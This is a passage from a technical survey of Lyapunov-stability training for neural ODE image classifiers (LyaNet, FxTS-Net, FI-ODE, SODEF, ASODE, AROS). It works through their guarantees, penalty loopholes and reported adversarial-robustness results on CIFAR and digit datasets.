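max(0, ∇V_y(h) · f(h, x, t) + cV_y(h))

where c is the required rate of decrease, which the LyaNet paper writes as κ. The second term is the same violation that the projection removes from the velocity. In the example with class 1 correct, the velocity (1, −1) has a penalty of 0, (1, 0) has 0.19 and (−1, 1) has 1.69.

The Lyapunov loss integrates this penalty along the trajectory from time 0 to time 1 and averages over the training examples. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues prove that if it is exactly zero, every training example satisfies

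V_y(h(t)) ≤ V_y(h(0))e^(−ct)

The penalty is continuous and never negative, so if its integral is zero, the penalty is zero at every moment and the exponential bound follows as before.

Since V_y is the classification loss, the theorem gives a rate at which the error disappears. If the network starts with equal probabilities for ten classes, V_y starts at log 10, about 2.3. Once V_y is below log 2, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the network predicts it. A rate of c just above 1.2 guarantees this by time 1. With 100 classes, c has to be about 1.9.

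In practice training does not bring the loss to exactly zero, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave that case to future work. For a single trajectory, the earlier argument still gives a bound. If the penalty at time t is r(t), then dV/dt ≤ −cV + r(t). Multiplying by e^(ct) and integrating gives

V_y(h(1)) ≤ V_y(h(0))e^(−c) + R

where R is the integral of r from 0 to 1. A small remaining penalty therefore does little harm on the trajectory it belongs to. But the Lyapunov loss is an average, so R may be large for some training examples, and it may be large for images outside the training set.

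LyaNet misclassified 17.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If c is above 1.2 and the probabilities start out equal, the exponential bound would make every answer correct, so the decrease condition must fail somewhere along the trajectory of each misclassified image.

### Training without a solver

Conventional training of a neural ODE solves the equation for every image and differentiates through the solution. Computing the penalty at a single state requires only the state, the time, the image and the label, so Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use a Monte Carlo algorithm. Each training step draws a labelled image and random states and times, adds up the penalties there and adjusts the weights to lower the sum. The computer can evaluate all the samples in parallel, without a solver. The researchers found that 500 samples were enough for a 100-dimensional state.

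The samples have to cover the states the network will visit. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues draw them from a box around the origin with corners at ±s in every dimension, and choose s so that the loss at the correct class's corner is e^(−c). Trajectories start at the origin, but in high dimensions almost all of the box lies far from it. For high-dimensional states, the researchers therefore choose a random distance from the origin and then a random direction, which puts more samples near the centre.

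A larger c makes the state converge faster, but the network then needs larger velocities and is harder to train. A larger c also makes the box larger. If the state holds the scores of ten classes directly, raising c from 1 to 5 increases s from about 1.5 to 3.6 and the volume of the box about 6,000-fold, so the same number of samples covers the box far more thinly.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues describe the sampled objective as an upper bound on the Lyapunov loss. This is true if the sampled objective is zero over the whole box, because the penalty is then zero on every trajectory inside it. A small average is much weaker evidence, because a trajectory takes up almost none of the box, and the penalty can be large along it while the average over the box is close to zero.

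A second algorithm handles states with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. It solves the equation and checks whether V_y has fallen far enough between successive points on the computed trajectory. This puts the checks in the right place, but training needs a solver again.

The penalty does change how the state moves. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues took 512 CIFAR-100 test images that the networks classified correctly and measured what the loss would have been if inference had stopped early. In both architectures they tried, the loss fell much faster after Lyapunov training than after conventional training, so a user could stop the computation early to save time. The test leaves out misclassified images, so it measures how fast the state reaches the right answer when it gets there.

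### Converging before a deadline

An exponential bound never reaches zero, and its value at time T depends on the initial value of V. With c = 5, the bound at time 1 is 0.0067 if V starts at 1, but 0.67 if V starts at 100. The classifier has to use the state the network has reached at time T.

Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, replace exponential stability with fixed-time stability, which requires V to reach zero by a deadline that is the same for every starting state. Their condition is

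dV/dt ≤ −α₁V^(1+1/μ) − α₂V^(1−1/μ)

with α₁ and α₂ positive and μ greater than 1. The first term speeds up the fall when V is large, and the second when V is small. For example, if μ = 2 and V = 0.0001, then V^(1−1/μ) is 0.01, a hundred times V itself.

The deadline follows from a change of variable. Let z = V^(1/μ). By the chain rule, the condition becomes

dz/dt ≤ −(α₁z² + α₂)/μ

so the time that z takes to fall from z₀ to zero is at most

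∫₀^z₀ μ dz/(α₁z² + α₂) = μ/√(α₁α₂) · arctan(z₀√(α₁/α₂))

The arctangent stays below π/2 however large z₀ is. The settling time is therefore at most

μπ/(2√(α₁α₂))

The best setting in Luo and colleagues' tests, μ = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = 1, gives a deadline of 0.993, just before the network stops at T = 1. A trajectory that starts with V = 1 must arrive by time 0.80, and one that starts with V = 100 by time 0.97. The other five settings also have deadlines just below 1, so the tests compare different ways of meeting roughly the same deadline.

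FxTS-Net also uses a different V, half the squared distance to a target state h*:

V(h) = ½|h − h*|²

To find h*, the training algorithm starts from the final state h(T) and takes three gradient steps that lower the classification loss. This V has a single minimum for any loss function, so the loss needs no truncation. The drawback is that h* differs between examples and changes as the network learns.

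The training objective is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty on violations of the fixed-time condition. Luo and colleagues point out that penalising violations only on the clean trajectory covers too few states, because a small perturbation may move the trajectory to other states. They therefore perturb the extracted features in random directions, by up to 1.2 times the features' length. The algorithm computes 102 perturbed trajectories and evaluates the penalty at five points in time along each. This takes more computation than drawing states from a box, but the sampled states are ones that perturbed inputs might reach.

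Luo and colleagues prove that zero penalty makes the trajectory reach h* by the deadline. With their best setting, however, a continuous velocity cannot achieve zero penalty unless the state starts at h*. Let r be the distance to h*, so that V = r²/2. For μ = 2 and α₂ = 1, the second term alone requires

dr/dt ≤ −1/√2

The state must approach h* at a speed of at least 0.71, however close it is, and then stop instantly. A continuous velocity cannot drop to zero in an instant, so the state overshoots, V rises and the penalty becomes positive. Standard neural networks are continuous, so they can approximate the required behaviour but not match it exactly. The deadline is a training target, and the theorem does not guarantee that the trained network meets it.

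### The gain in clean accuracy did not last

Both methods slightly improved clean accuracy in the papers that introduced them. In a later comparison, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that both reduced it. Their paper shares three authors with *FxTS-Net*. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and source | Plain neural ODE | Projection | LyaNet | FxTS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues | 81.50 | – | 82.78 | – |
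| CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues, 2024 | 82.36 | – | 82.47 | 83.79 |
| CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 91.45 | 90.03 | 88.34 | 88.52 |
| CIFAR-100, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues | 58.43 | – | 58.93 | – |
| CIFAR-100, Luo and colleagues, 2024 | 58.73 | – | 59.52 | 60.93 |
| CIFAR-100, Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 70.81 | 69.55 | 70.24 | 70.20 |

The 2025 comparison used a different optimiser and a longer training schedule, and the plain neural ODE gained about nine points on CIFAR-10 and twelve on CIFAR-100. Both penalties scored below this stronger baseline on all four datasets, and below the projection on all but CIFAR-100. The paper promoted a rival design, but FxTS-Net was largely the same team's work, so they had no obvious reason to understate its results. The early gains probably came largely from poorly trained baselines.

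An experiment in the 2025 paper suggests that faster convergence is one reason for the loss of accuracy. The rival design normally trains V to fall at a prescribed rate. When Luo and colleagues instead required V to fall at least that fast, as the Lyapunov loss does, it fell twice as fast on average and clean accuracy dropped from 90.74% to 89.81%.

In the timing tests on CIFAR-10, LyaNet, which is trained with a penalty, took 41.61 seconds per training epoch, more than the plain neural ODE but much less than the projection. Inference took 5.438 seconds, longer than with the projection and more than four times as long as with the plain model. The penalty itself adds no work at inference, so much of the delay probably comes from an extra module that feeds image features into the dynamics. This module brings LyaNet to 19.6 million parameters, about 8 million more than the plain model.

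### States that the penalty never checked

Manek and Kolter had already objected that stability penalties reveal little about states outside the training data. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that shares two authors with LyaNet, agrees, noting that zero loss on a finite set of samples does not prove that the condition holds between them, and that uniform sampling may need an impractical number of samples.

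Huang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without active control. The controller had to keep the vehicle inside a safe set, a sublevel set of V. They searched for 1,000 difficult starting states in this set and counted how many trajectories stayed inside. With LyaNet's original training, 90.2% did, compared with 58.0% for conventional training. Concentrating the training samples on the edge of the safe set raised LyaNet's result to 100%.

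If velocities point inward everywhere on the edge of the set, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there, whatever happens in the interior. This property, called forward invariance, is weaker than convergence but requires checking fewer states.

Huang and colleagues also turned the sampled checks into a proof. They covered the edge with a grid, tested the decrease condition at each grid point and bounded how much the result could change between neighbouring points. If the condition holds at every grid point by more than this bound, it holds along the whole edge. The controller trained with samples concentrated on the edge passed this test, but the one trained with LyaNet's original method did not.

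A grid with ten points along each of ten axes has ten billion points. Covering only the edge takes fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension. The projection needs no such check because its guarantee already covers every state, but it doesn't make the state go to the correct class.

The two methods can also work together. In FI-ODE's image classifier, the hidden state is itself a list of class probabilities, and the Lyapunov function is

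V_y(h) = 1 − (h_y − the largest other entry of h)

This function is zero only when the correct class has probability 1, which is now a finite state, so no truncation is necessary. It equals 1 when the correct class ties with its strongest competitor. A projection keeps the entries of h valid probabilities without using the label. Lyapunov training, which needs the label, then teaches the dynamics to move towards the correct class.

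## Can every training example be made its own stable equilibrium?

SODEF, a network by Kang and colleagues, treats the features of each training image as an equilibrium and controls the dynamics only near that point. Unlike the projection and the Lyapunov losses, it does not rely on a function V that must decrease along trajectories. If an attacker shifts the features slightly, the dynamics should return them to the clean image's features, and a fixed final layer then assigns the class. Under PGD, a standard iterative gradient attack, reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.21% for a plain neural ODE to 55.59% for SODEF.

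### From eigenvalues to a test on rows

Close to an equilibrium p, smooth dynamics are almost linear. If the state is p + δ, the displacement δ changes at the rate

dδ/dt ≈ Jδ

where J is the Jacobian of f at p. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of the i-th component of f with respect to the j-th coordinate of the state. A displacement along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ grows or shrinks as e^(λt). Complex eigenvalues make the state spiral, inwards if their real parts are negative. Lyapunov showed that the linear approximation is enough to prove stability: if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, p is asymptotically stable under the full equation. For dx/dt = x − x³, J is the single number 1 − 3x². It equals −2 at both stable resting points and +1 at the unstable one.

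The matrix [[−3, 1], [1, −2]] has eigenvalues of about −1.38 and −3.62, so every small displacement decays to zero. A Lyapunov function exists here even though SODEF never computes it. With V = 0.2δ₁² + 0.2δ₁δ₂ + 0.3δ₂², the linear dynamics give dV/dt = −(δ₁² + δ₂²).

Computing eigenvalues for every image at every training step would take a lot of computation, so Kang and colleagues use a condition that is easier to check, strict diagonal dominance. In each row, the absolute value of the diagonal entry must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. If the diagonal entries are also negative, every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The example is strictly diagonally dominant, since 3 > 1 in the first row and 2 > 1 in the second.

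To see why this works, suppose δᵢ is the largest coordinate of the displacement in absolute value and is positive. Its velocity is Jᵢᵢδᵢ plus contributions from the other coordinates, which add at most δᵢ times the sum of the other |Jᵢⱼ|. The negative diagonal term outweighs them, so δᵢ falls. If δᵢ is negative, the same argument shows that it rises towards zero. In the example, the diagonal entries exceed the sums of the other entries in their rows by 2 and 1 in absolute value, so the largest coordinate shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

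Dominance is therefore a stronger condition than negative eigenvalues, and a more useful one for a network that stops at a finite time. For example, diagonal dominance rules out the matrix [[−1, 5], [0, −1]]. Both of its eigenvalues are −1, yet the displacement (0, 1) almost doubles in length before it shrinks.

Neither condition sets a minimum size for the region of attraction. The equation dx/dt = −x + x²/r has a Jacobian of −1 at zero for every positive r, but any state that starts above r grows without bound. If r is 0.01, the safe margin on that side is also 0.01. The Zubov layer of Harting and colleagues gives the region's exact boundary, which a Jacobian at a single point cannot do.

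### An unstable Jacobian with a small penalty

Kang and colleagues start from three constraints on the features h(0) at which the dynamics begin. The speed |f(h(0))| must be below a small tolerance, each diagonal entry of J must be negative, and each row of J must be diagonally dominant. All three apply only on average over the data, so a diagonal entry that is −5 for half the images and +1 for the rest meets the second constraint with an average of −2, even though half the images violate it.

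For training, they turn the constraints into penalties. The loss for one image is the classification loss plus

|f(h(0))| + 0.05·exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + 0.05·exp(Σᵢ (−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|))

The exponentials stop the last two terms from falling without limit and swamping the classification loss. They also act on each image separately, so a good image can no longer fully compensate for a bad one. But within an image, the loss adds up the coordinates before it applies the exponential, so one strongly negative coordinate can hide a positive one:

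| Jacobian | Eigenvalues | Sum of diagonal entries | Sum in the dominance term | The two penalties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[−3, 1], [1, −2]] | −1.38 and −3.62 | −5 | −3 | 0.0028 |
| [[−10, 0], [0, 1]] | −10 and 1 | −9 | −11 | 0.000007 |

The second matrix is unstable, yet its penalty is about 400 times smaller. In the linear approximation, a displacement along its second coordinate grows 148-fold by T = 5, the usual stopping time in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The absolute value in the dominance term adds to the problem, because a diagonal entry of +1 lowers that term as much as −1 does.

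Penalising each row separately would close the gap. The single term Σᵢ exp(Jᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ|) covers both the sign and dominance conditions. It equals 0.50 for the stable matrix and 2.72 for the unstable one.

On this reading of the published equation (7), a low penalty does not prove that an image's Jacobian is stable, but a trained network may still have stable Jacobians. In the supplement to the SODEF paper, Kang, Song and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the features. After SODEF training, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, whereas many in the plain neural ODE have positive real parts. The penalties evidently pushed the dynamics toward stability.

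### Equilibria cannot fill a region

In theory, every example in a finite training set can be made its own stable equilibrium. Kang and colleagues show that for any finite set of feature points, with a stable Jacobian chosen for each, some smooth f has all those points as equilibria with exactly those Jacobians. But the classifier also has to handle new images, whose features may fall anywhere in a continuous range.

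Lemma 3 of the SODEF paper shows that the idea cannot extend to such a range. If f is zero throughout an open set, it doesn't change from one point of the set to the next, so its Jacobian there is zero and so are all the eigenvalues. There is also a more direct argument. An attracting equilibrium has to pull in its neighbours, but here the neighbours are equilibria too and stay where they are. (Kang and colleagues write "Lyapunov-stable" for equilibria whose eigenvalues have negative real parts. In the terms used here, those equilibria are asymptotically stable, while motionless dynamics are stable only in the weaker sense.)

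Theorem 4 gives a weaker result, which allows the dynamics a small average speed at the features instead of none. It assumes that different classes have non-overlapping sets of features, that the feature extractor never gives two images the same features, and that the features are not spread uniformly over any part of a class's set. Under these assumptions, for any tolerance on the speed, some f satisfies all three average constraints and has at least one stable equilibrium in each class's set.

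The proof, which Kang and colleagues give in the supplement, is short. Choose a point p inside each class's set and let

f(h) = −β(h − p)

on that set, with a small positive β. The Jacobian is −β on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so it is stable and dominant everywhere in the set. Making β small enough keeps the speed below the tolerance.

A small β also makes perturbations shrink slowly. If a class's features extend to a distance of 10 from p and the speed may not exceed 0.1, β can be at most 0.01. A perturbation then shrinks by only about 5% by T = 5. The theorem shows that the constraints are compatible, but dynamics that satisfy them may give almost no protection.

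Fast recovery is possible only if the features are tightly clustered. For a one-dimensional state, if f has a slope of −1 or steeper between two features of the same class and the speed at both is at most 0.1, the features can be no more than 0.2 apart. SODEF normally trains the feature extractor together with the dynamics, so the extractor can learn to gather each class into a few tight groups.

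### Why a low speed is not enough

SODEF's speed penalty resembles that of TisODE, an earlier defence based on a different argument. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) removed time from f, so that the velocity depends only on the state, and added a "steady-state loss" with a weight of 0.1. To compute this loss, they integrated |f| coordinate by coordinate along the clean trajectory from T to 2T, after the network would normally have stopped, and took the length of the resulting vector.

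If a perturbation moves the starting state to a point that the clean trajectory reaches at a later time T′, the perturbed trajectory runs T′ ahead of the clean one. At time T, it is where the clean trajectory will be at T + T′. The two outputs are close if the clean state barely moves after T.

The argument covers only displacements along the trajectory, and an attacker can also push the state sideways. For example, if dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = y, a clean state at the origin never moves, so the steady-state loss is zero, but any displacement in y grows 2.7-fold by time 1. The loss is also zero for Kang and colleagues' motionless dynamics, which make the ODE an identity map. SODEF's two Jacobian penalties do discourage both cases, adding up to 0.057 for the first example and 0.1 for the identity map, against 0.0028 for the stable matrix in the table.

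The gains from TisODE were mostly modest. Yan and colleagues trained it and a plain neural ODE on the same mixture of clean and noisy images. TisODE raised accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 28.2% on photographs of house numbers, with a perturbation limit of 5/255, and from 13.0% to 13.2% on handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3. The largest improvement on the digits was against the weaker, single-step fast gradient sign method, where accuracy rose from 19.9% to 26.5% at a limit of 0.5.

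### Dynamics that act on the image and change with time

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) moved the equilibria from the features to the images. In its network, ASODE, the hidden state starts as the image, the dynamics remove the perturbation, and an ordinary classifier receives the result. This removes one weakness of SODEF, whose feature extractor can amplify the perturbation before the stable dynamics begin. However, the state is much larger in ASODE. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 dimensions, and the Jacobian of the dynamics has about 9.4 million entries.

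Li and colleagues also object that SODEF keeps perturbations from growing but does not remove them, and give dx/dt = 0 as an example. SODEF's eigenvalue condition excludes that equation and makes perturbations shrink, so the objection seems to come from the name "Lyapunov-stable".

ASODE also lets the velocity depend on time, f(h, t), which complicates the eigenvalue test. One can freeze the system at any instant and compute the eigenvalues of its Jacobian, but the moving system may be unstable even if every frozen one is stable. A standard example is dδ/dt = A(t)δ with

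A(t) = [[−1 + 1.5cos²t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t], [−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5sin²t]]

Both eigenvalues have a real part of −0.25 at every instant, yet the trajectory that starts at (1, 0) is e^(t/2)(cos t, −sin t), which grows without limit.

Li and colleagues therefore require f to change slowly, and their theorem bounds the rate. For example, suppose each frozen system shrinks displacements to at most 2e^(−t) times their initial size, and its Jacobian always has a norm of at most 3. Then the velocity at any state can change by only about 0.6% of that state's distance to the equilibrium per unit of time.

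Diagonal dominance, which ASODE also tries to impose, would make this requirement unnecessary for the linearised system, because the argument about the largest coordinate uses only the Jacobian at the current moment. If every diagonal entry is always negative and its magnitude exceeds the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row by some fixed margin, displacements shrink however quickly the Jacobian changes. The argument does not apply to the example above because its diagonal entries are sometimes positive.

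However, the published training loss does not enforce the sign of the diagonal entries. SODEF penalises their sum, but ASODE penalises the sum of −|Jᵢᵢ|, so entries of +10 and −10 incur the same penalty. Li and colleagues partly compensate with another term, which samples perturbed copies of each training image and penalises the network if the dynamics fail to bring them back to the clean one. This rewards recovery directly, but only from the sampled perturbations.

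Lemma 3 is also a problem for ASODE. Li and colleagues treat the clean images as a collection of solid balls in pixel space, since a tiny change to a clean image leaves it clean, and they aim to make every point in those balls an asymptotically stable equilibrium. But a point inside a ball is surrounded by other equilibria, which stay where they are and so cannot converge to it. Making the dynamics depend on time does not help, because f(h, t) must be zero at each of these points at all times. The aim is achievable only for isolated images, such as those in the training set.

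In Li and colleagues' tests under PGD, ASODE scored 46.85% on handwritten digits and 57.35% on CIFAR-10, while SODEF scored 45.25% and 55.59%. The comparison is hard to trust because both SODEF scores match those in the original SODEF paper to two decimal places, although Li and colleagues say they re-implemented the baselines and the two papers state different perturbation limits for CIFAR-10 (0.031 and 0.1).

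### Does a perturbed image have to return to its own features?

Luo and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach. They argue that classification only requires a perturbed image to reach the region of the correct class, so tying it to the features of one particular clean image is an unnecessary constraint.

The constraint can discourage useful movement. Under the equation dx/dt = x − x³, a feature at 0.5 moves towards the resting point at +1, away from the border between the two classes. SODEF penalises this movement by its speed, which is 0.375 at that point. However, features that stay where they are keep their original classification, which should protect clean accuracy. When Luo and colleagues trained SODEF on CIFAR-10 themselves, its clean accuracy was 90.19%, lower than the plain neural ODE's but higher than LyaNet's and FxTS-Net's.

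The closest thing to a reply appeared before the objection, in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023). The six researchers, three of whom had worked on SODEF, concede that stability alone does not make a classifier robust, since a single equilibrium may attract every class. They explain SODEF's final layer as a way to make different classes converge to different equilibria. On this account the equilibria belong to classes rather than individual images, and the proof of Theorem 4 also uses one equilibrium per class. The training loss fits this account less well, because it penalises movement at every training feature, with a weight 20 times that of each Jacobian penalty.

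One of Kang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that individual equilibria are not essential. They replaced f with −CCᵀh, where C is a trainable 10-by-10 matrix. If C is invertible, these dynamics have exactly one equilibrium, at zero, which attracts every image regardless of class. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was still 29.2%, compared with 18.8% for linear dynamics without the stability constraint. No image had its own equilibrium in this network, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as the general contraction of the state before the network stopped.

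Luo and colleagues' design, which learns a region for each class, was more robust than SODEF in their tests. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy averaged 57.12% over five attacks at two perturbation limits, compared with 47.14% for SODEF. The designs also differ in their classifiers and in most of their training loss, so the ten-point gap cannot be attributed to using classes rather than individual images. A cleaner test would change only SODEF's speed penalty, so that features could move freely towards the centre of their class.

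## How are classes kept apart if every state is pulled to an equilibrium?

The simplest stable dynamics, dh/dt = −h, shrink every state towards the origin:

h(T) = e^(−T)h(0)

With T = 5, an attacker who moves the starting state by 1 moves the final state by less than 0.007. The gap between classes also shrinks. If the features of two classes start 10 apart, they end less than 0.07 apart, so the perturbation is still a tenth of the gap. A linear classifier therefore gains no robustness from this contraction. Its score for class i is wᵢ · h(T) + bᵢ, and weights 148 times as large give exactly the scores that the original weights would have given h(0). Every decision boundary available after the dynamics was also available before them, and the attacker needs the same perturbation to cross it.

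Under any linear dynamics, dh/dt = Ah, the final state is an invertible matrix times the starting state, and the classifier's weights can absorb that matrix. This holds even if the dynamics contract faster in some directions than in others. If the eigenvalues of A all have negative real parts, the origin is the only equilibrium and every state converges to it. Ehrhardt and colleagues set the proof of this as an exercise.

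Zhao and colleagues describe this problem in GRAND, a neural ODE for graph data, where the features of all nodes converge to one point whatever their class. If an attacker changes the graph's edges, all features still converge to a single equilibrium, so the network is stable against that kind of change too. They conclude that even the two kinds of stability together may not make the classifications robust.

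Luo and colleagues object to the projection on similar grounds, because it pulls the features of all classes towards one equilibrium and shrinks the gaps between them. Smaller gaps are harmful only if they shrink faster than the perturbations. Under dh/dt = −h, both shrink in proportion.

Dynamics can only help if they contract distances within a class more than distances between classes. A system with two equilibria cannot contract distances everywhere, because the distance between the equilibria stays fixed. Distances have to grow somewhere between them. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, distances grow where x is between about −0.58 and 0.58 and shrink outside that range. Suppose the features of one class lie between 0.5 and 0.8 and those of another between −0.8 and −0.5. The gap between the classes starts at about three times the spread within each. By time 3, the gap has doubled and the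 spread has fallen to 0.003, so the ratio is above 600.

The feature extractor still has to put the two classes on opposite sides of zero and well away from it. Designs for keeping classes apart differ mainly in how they encourage this during training.

### Fixed directions for the classes

In SODEF, Kang and colleagues choose the weights of the final layer before training and never change them. Each class l has a unit vector v_l, and its score is v_l · h(T). They choose the vectors so that the largest cosine between any two is as small as possible.

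For k classes, the smallest possible value is 1/(1 − k). To see why, let a be the largest dot product between any two of the vectors. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ |v₁ + … + vₖ|² ≤ k + k(k − 1)a

The squared lengths of the vectors contribute k, and each of the k(k − 1) cross terms is at most a. Rearranging gives a ≥ −1/(k − 1), or equivalently a ≥ 1/(1 − k).

Kang and colleagues reach this limit with a matrix B that has 1 on the diagonal and 1/(1 − k) everywhere else. They decompose it as B = UΣUᵀ and take the columns of QΣ^(1/2)Uᵀ as the class vectors, where Q is any matrix with orthonormal columns that places the vectors in the space of hidden states. A simpler recipe gives the same arrangement: take k perpendicular unit vectors, subtract their average from each, and rescale the results to length 1. For three classes this gives

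(2, −1, −1)/√6, (−1, 2, −1)/√6 and (−1, −1, 2)/√6

With three classes, the dot product of any two of the unit vectors is −3/6 = −1/2, so they are 120° apart. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, so the angle is about 96° and the tips of the vectors are 1.49 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors.

Among final states of a given length, the one pointing along v_y has the lowest classification loss for class y, so training pulls each class towards its own direction. However, the equilibria depend only on f, not on the layer, so the classes spread out only if training changes the feature extractor and the dynamics in response.

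### Most of the gain came without the dynamics

On handwritten digits attacked with PGD, SODEF's accuracy was 45.25% with the fixed layer and 34.9% with a trainable one. The table for this comparison gives a perturbation limit of 0.1 and a clean accuracy of 95%. The paper's main results list the same 45.25% with a limit of 0.3 and a clean accuracy of 99.44%, so some of the labels must be wrong.

Kang and colleagues also added the fixed layer to networks without SODEF's stability penalties. On CIFAR-10, it raised a plain neural ODE's accuracy from 12.9% to 47.6% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, but only from 7.8% to 14.7% under PGD. TisODE's accuracy under PGD rose from 7.4% to 16.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 81.8%. On handwritten digits under PGD, the layer raised TisODE's accuracy from 0.4% to 20.2%, while the plain neural ODE stayed at 0.3%.

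Smaller CIFAR-10 experiments in the supplement let us compare the contributions of the layer and the dynamics. Their stable dynamics are linear, −CCᵀh, with a single equilibrium. The table gives percentage accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

| Final layer | No dynamics | Stable linear dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Fixed class vectors | 20.5 | 29.2 |

The fixed layer added about 18 points without the dynamics and 24 with them. The dynamics added 3 points with a trainable layer and 9 with the fixed one. Clean accuracy was between 91.3% and 93.6% in all four cases. When a random orthogonal matrix replaced the chosen vectors, the network with stable dynamics scored 24.7%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the exact angles.

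Since these dynamics are linear, a trainable final layer could compute exactly the same scores from the features as the fixed layer does. The difference between 5.6% and 29.2% therefore cannot come from decision boundaries that only the fixed layer can produce. Either training with the fixed layer produced a better feature extractor, or the fixed layer made PGD worse at finding adversarial inputs that still existed.

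With SODEF's nonlinear dynamics, the feature extractor seems to matter less. Kang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a pretrained CIFAR-100 network's feature extractor. Adding SODEF raised accuracy under PGD from 2.39% to 17.32%, and training the whole extractor raised it to 22.35%. They suggest that the frozen extractor did less well because its features were not diverse enough. Even so, about three-quarters of the gain came without training the extractor's earlier layers.

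### What can a layer do if it preserves distances?

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, try to separate equilibria with an orthogonal layer, which they place after the stable part of the network. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects the space, so

|Qa − Qb| = |a − b|

for any two states a and b. It cannot move two equilibria further apart. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it discards some directions, so distances can only stay the same or shrink.

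The orthogonal final layer can still change what the earlier layers learn. If there are two classes and the network has to give the correct one a probability of 99%, the correct class's score must exceed the other by log 99, about 4.6. An ordinary final layer can produce this difference from two almost identical states by using very large weights, but an orthogonal layer's two weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Their difference therefore has length √2, so the state has to be at least 4.6/√2, about 3.25, from the decision boundary. The classification loss then pushes the earlier layers to create that distance.

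SODEF's final layer works in much the same way. With ten classes, it multiplies every distance by 1.05 in the directions it uses, so it is almost orthogonal.

The earlier layers can achieve the required distance between classes simply by multiplying all features by a large number. This also enlarges the attacker's perturbation, so the classifier is no more robust than before. An orthogonal layer is therefore useful only with something that limits how much perturbations grow, such as adversarial training or a stability penalty that contracts them.

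### Two kinds of data instead of ten classes

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) uses all three in a simpler task. Its network, AROS, decides whether an image is in-distribution (of the same kind as the training data) or out-of-distribution, while an attacker tries to make it mistake either kind for the other. Because there are only two answers, AROS has to keep in-distribution and out-of-distribution equilibria apart but doesn't have to separate object classes from each other.

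Mirzaei and Mathis first train an ordinary classifier adversarially on the in-distribution images, then remove its last layer and use the rest as a feature extractor. They have no out-of-distribution images for training, so they create fake features instead. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draw random points from it and keep only those very unlikely under it. These fake features lie near the edges of the real classes. The researchers then train a neural ODE with an orthogonal two-output layer to tell real features from fake ones, using a loss based on SODEF's.

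Mirzaei and Mathis write that the two kinds of data converge to distinct equilibria, but one equilibrium for each kind would hardly be enough. The fake features surround the clusters of real ones, so a single in-distribution region would have to include every cluster while excluding the fringe around it. The training loss does not require a single equilibrium for each kind. Like SODEF's loss, it penalises the speed at every feature, real or fake, which encourages each feature to become its own equilibrium.

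The detectors were compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random out-of-distribution image a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, AROS scored 88.2% on clean images and 80.1% under a 1,000-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The best earlier detector in the comparison scored 75.6% and 37.8%. AutoAttack lowered AROS's score slightly further, to 78.9%. Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 82.0% on clean images and 74.0% under PGD. The detector with the best clean average, 93.4%, fell to 1.6% under attack.

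Mirzaei and Mathis also replaced the components one at a time. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Version | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Random noise as fake features | 85.3 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary two-output layer | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Feature extractor without adversarial training | 90.1 | 56.7 |
| Classification loss only, no stability penalties | 81.4 | 17.6 |

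The orthogonal layer adds almost 13 points on this pair of datasets, and between 5 and 12 points on the five other pairs Mirzaei and Mathis tried. The full model's standard deviation over ten runs was 1.6 points on this pair, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adversarial training matters more. Without it, AROS scores below SODEF, which reached 65.3% when they turned it into a detector with a standard scoring rule.

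Removing the stability penalties did by far the most damage, but it is unclear what they did. SODEF penalises exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ), which is small when the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are negative. The AROS paper prints exp(−Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) in both the main text and the appendix. This term is 148 for the stable matrix [[−3, 1], [1, −2]], but 0.007 if the diagonal entries are changed to +3 and +2, which would make displacements grow. The accompanying text describes the intended effect correctly, so the minus sign may be a misprint. If the training code also contains it, training favoured unstable dynamics, and Lyapunov stability would not explain the result.

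### A Lyapunov function that ends at the region's edge

In all these designs, the classifier comes after the dynamics and has no direct connection to the regions of attraction. Luo and colleagues' Zubov-Net instead gives each class a Lyapunov function and uses these functions as the classifier.

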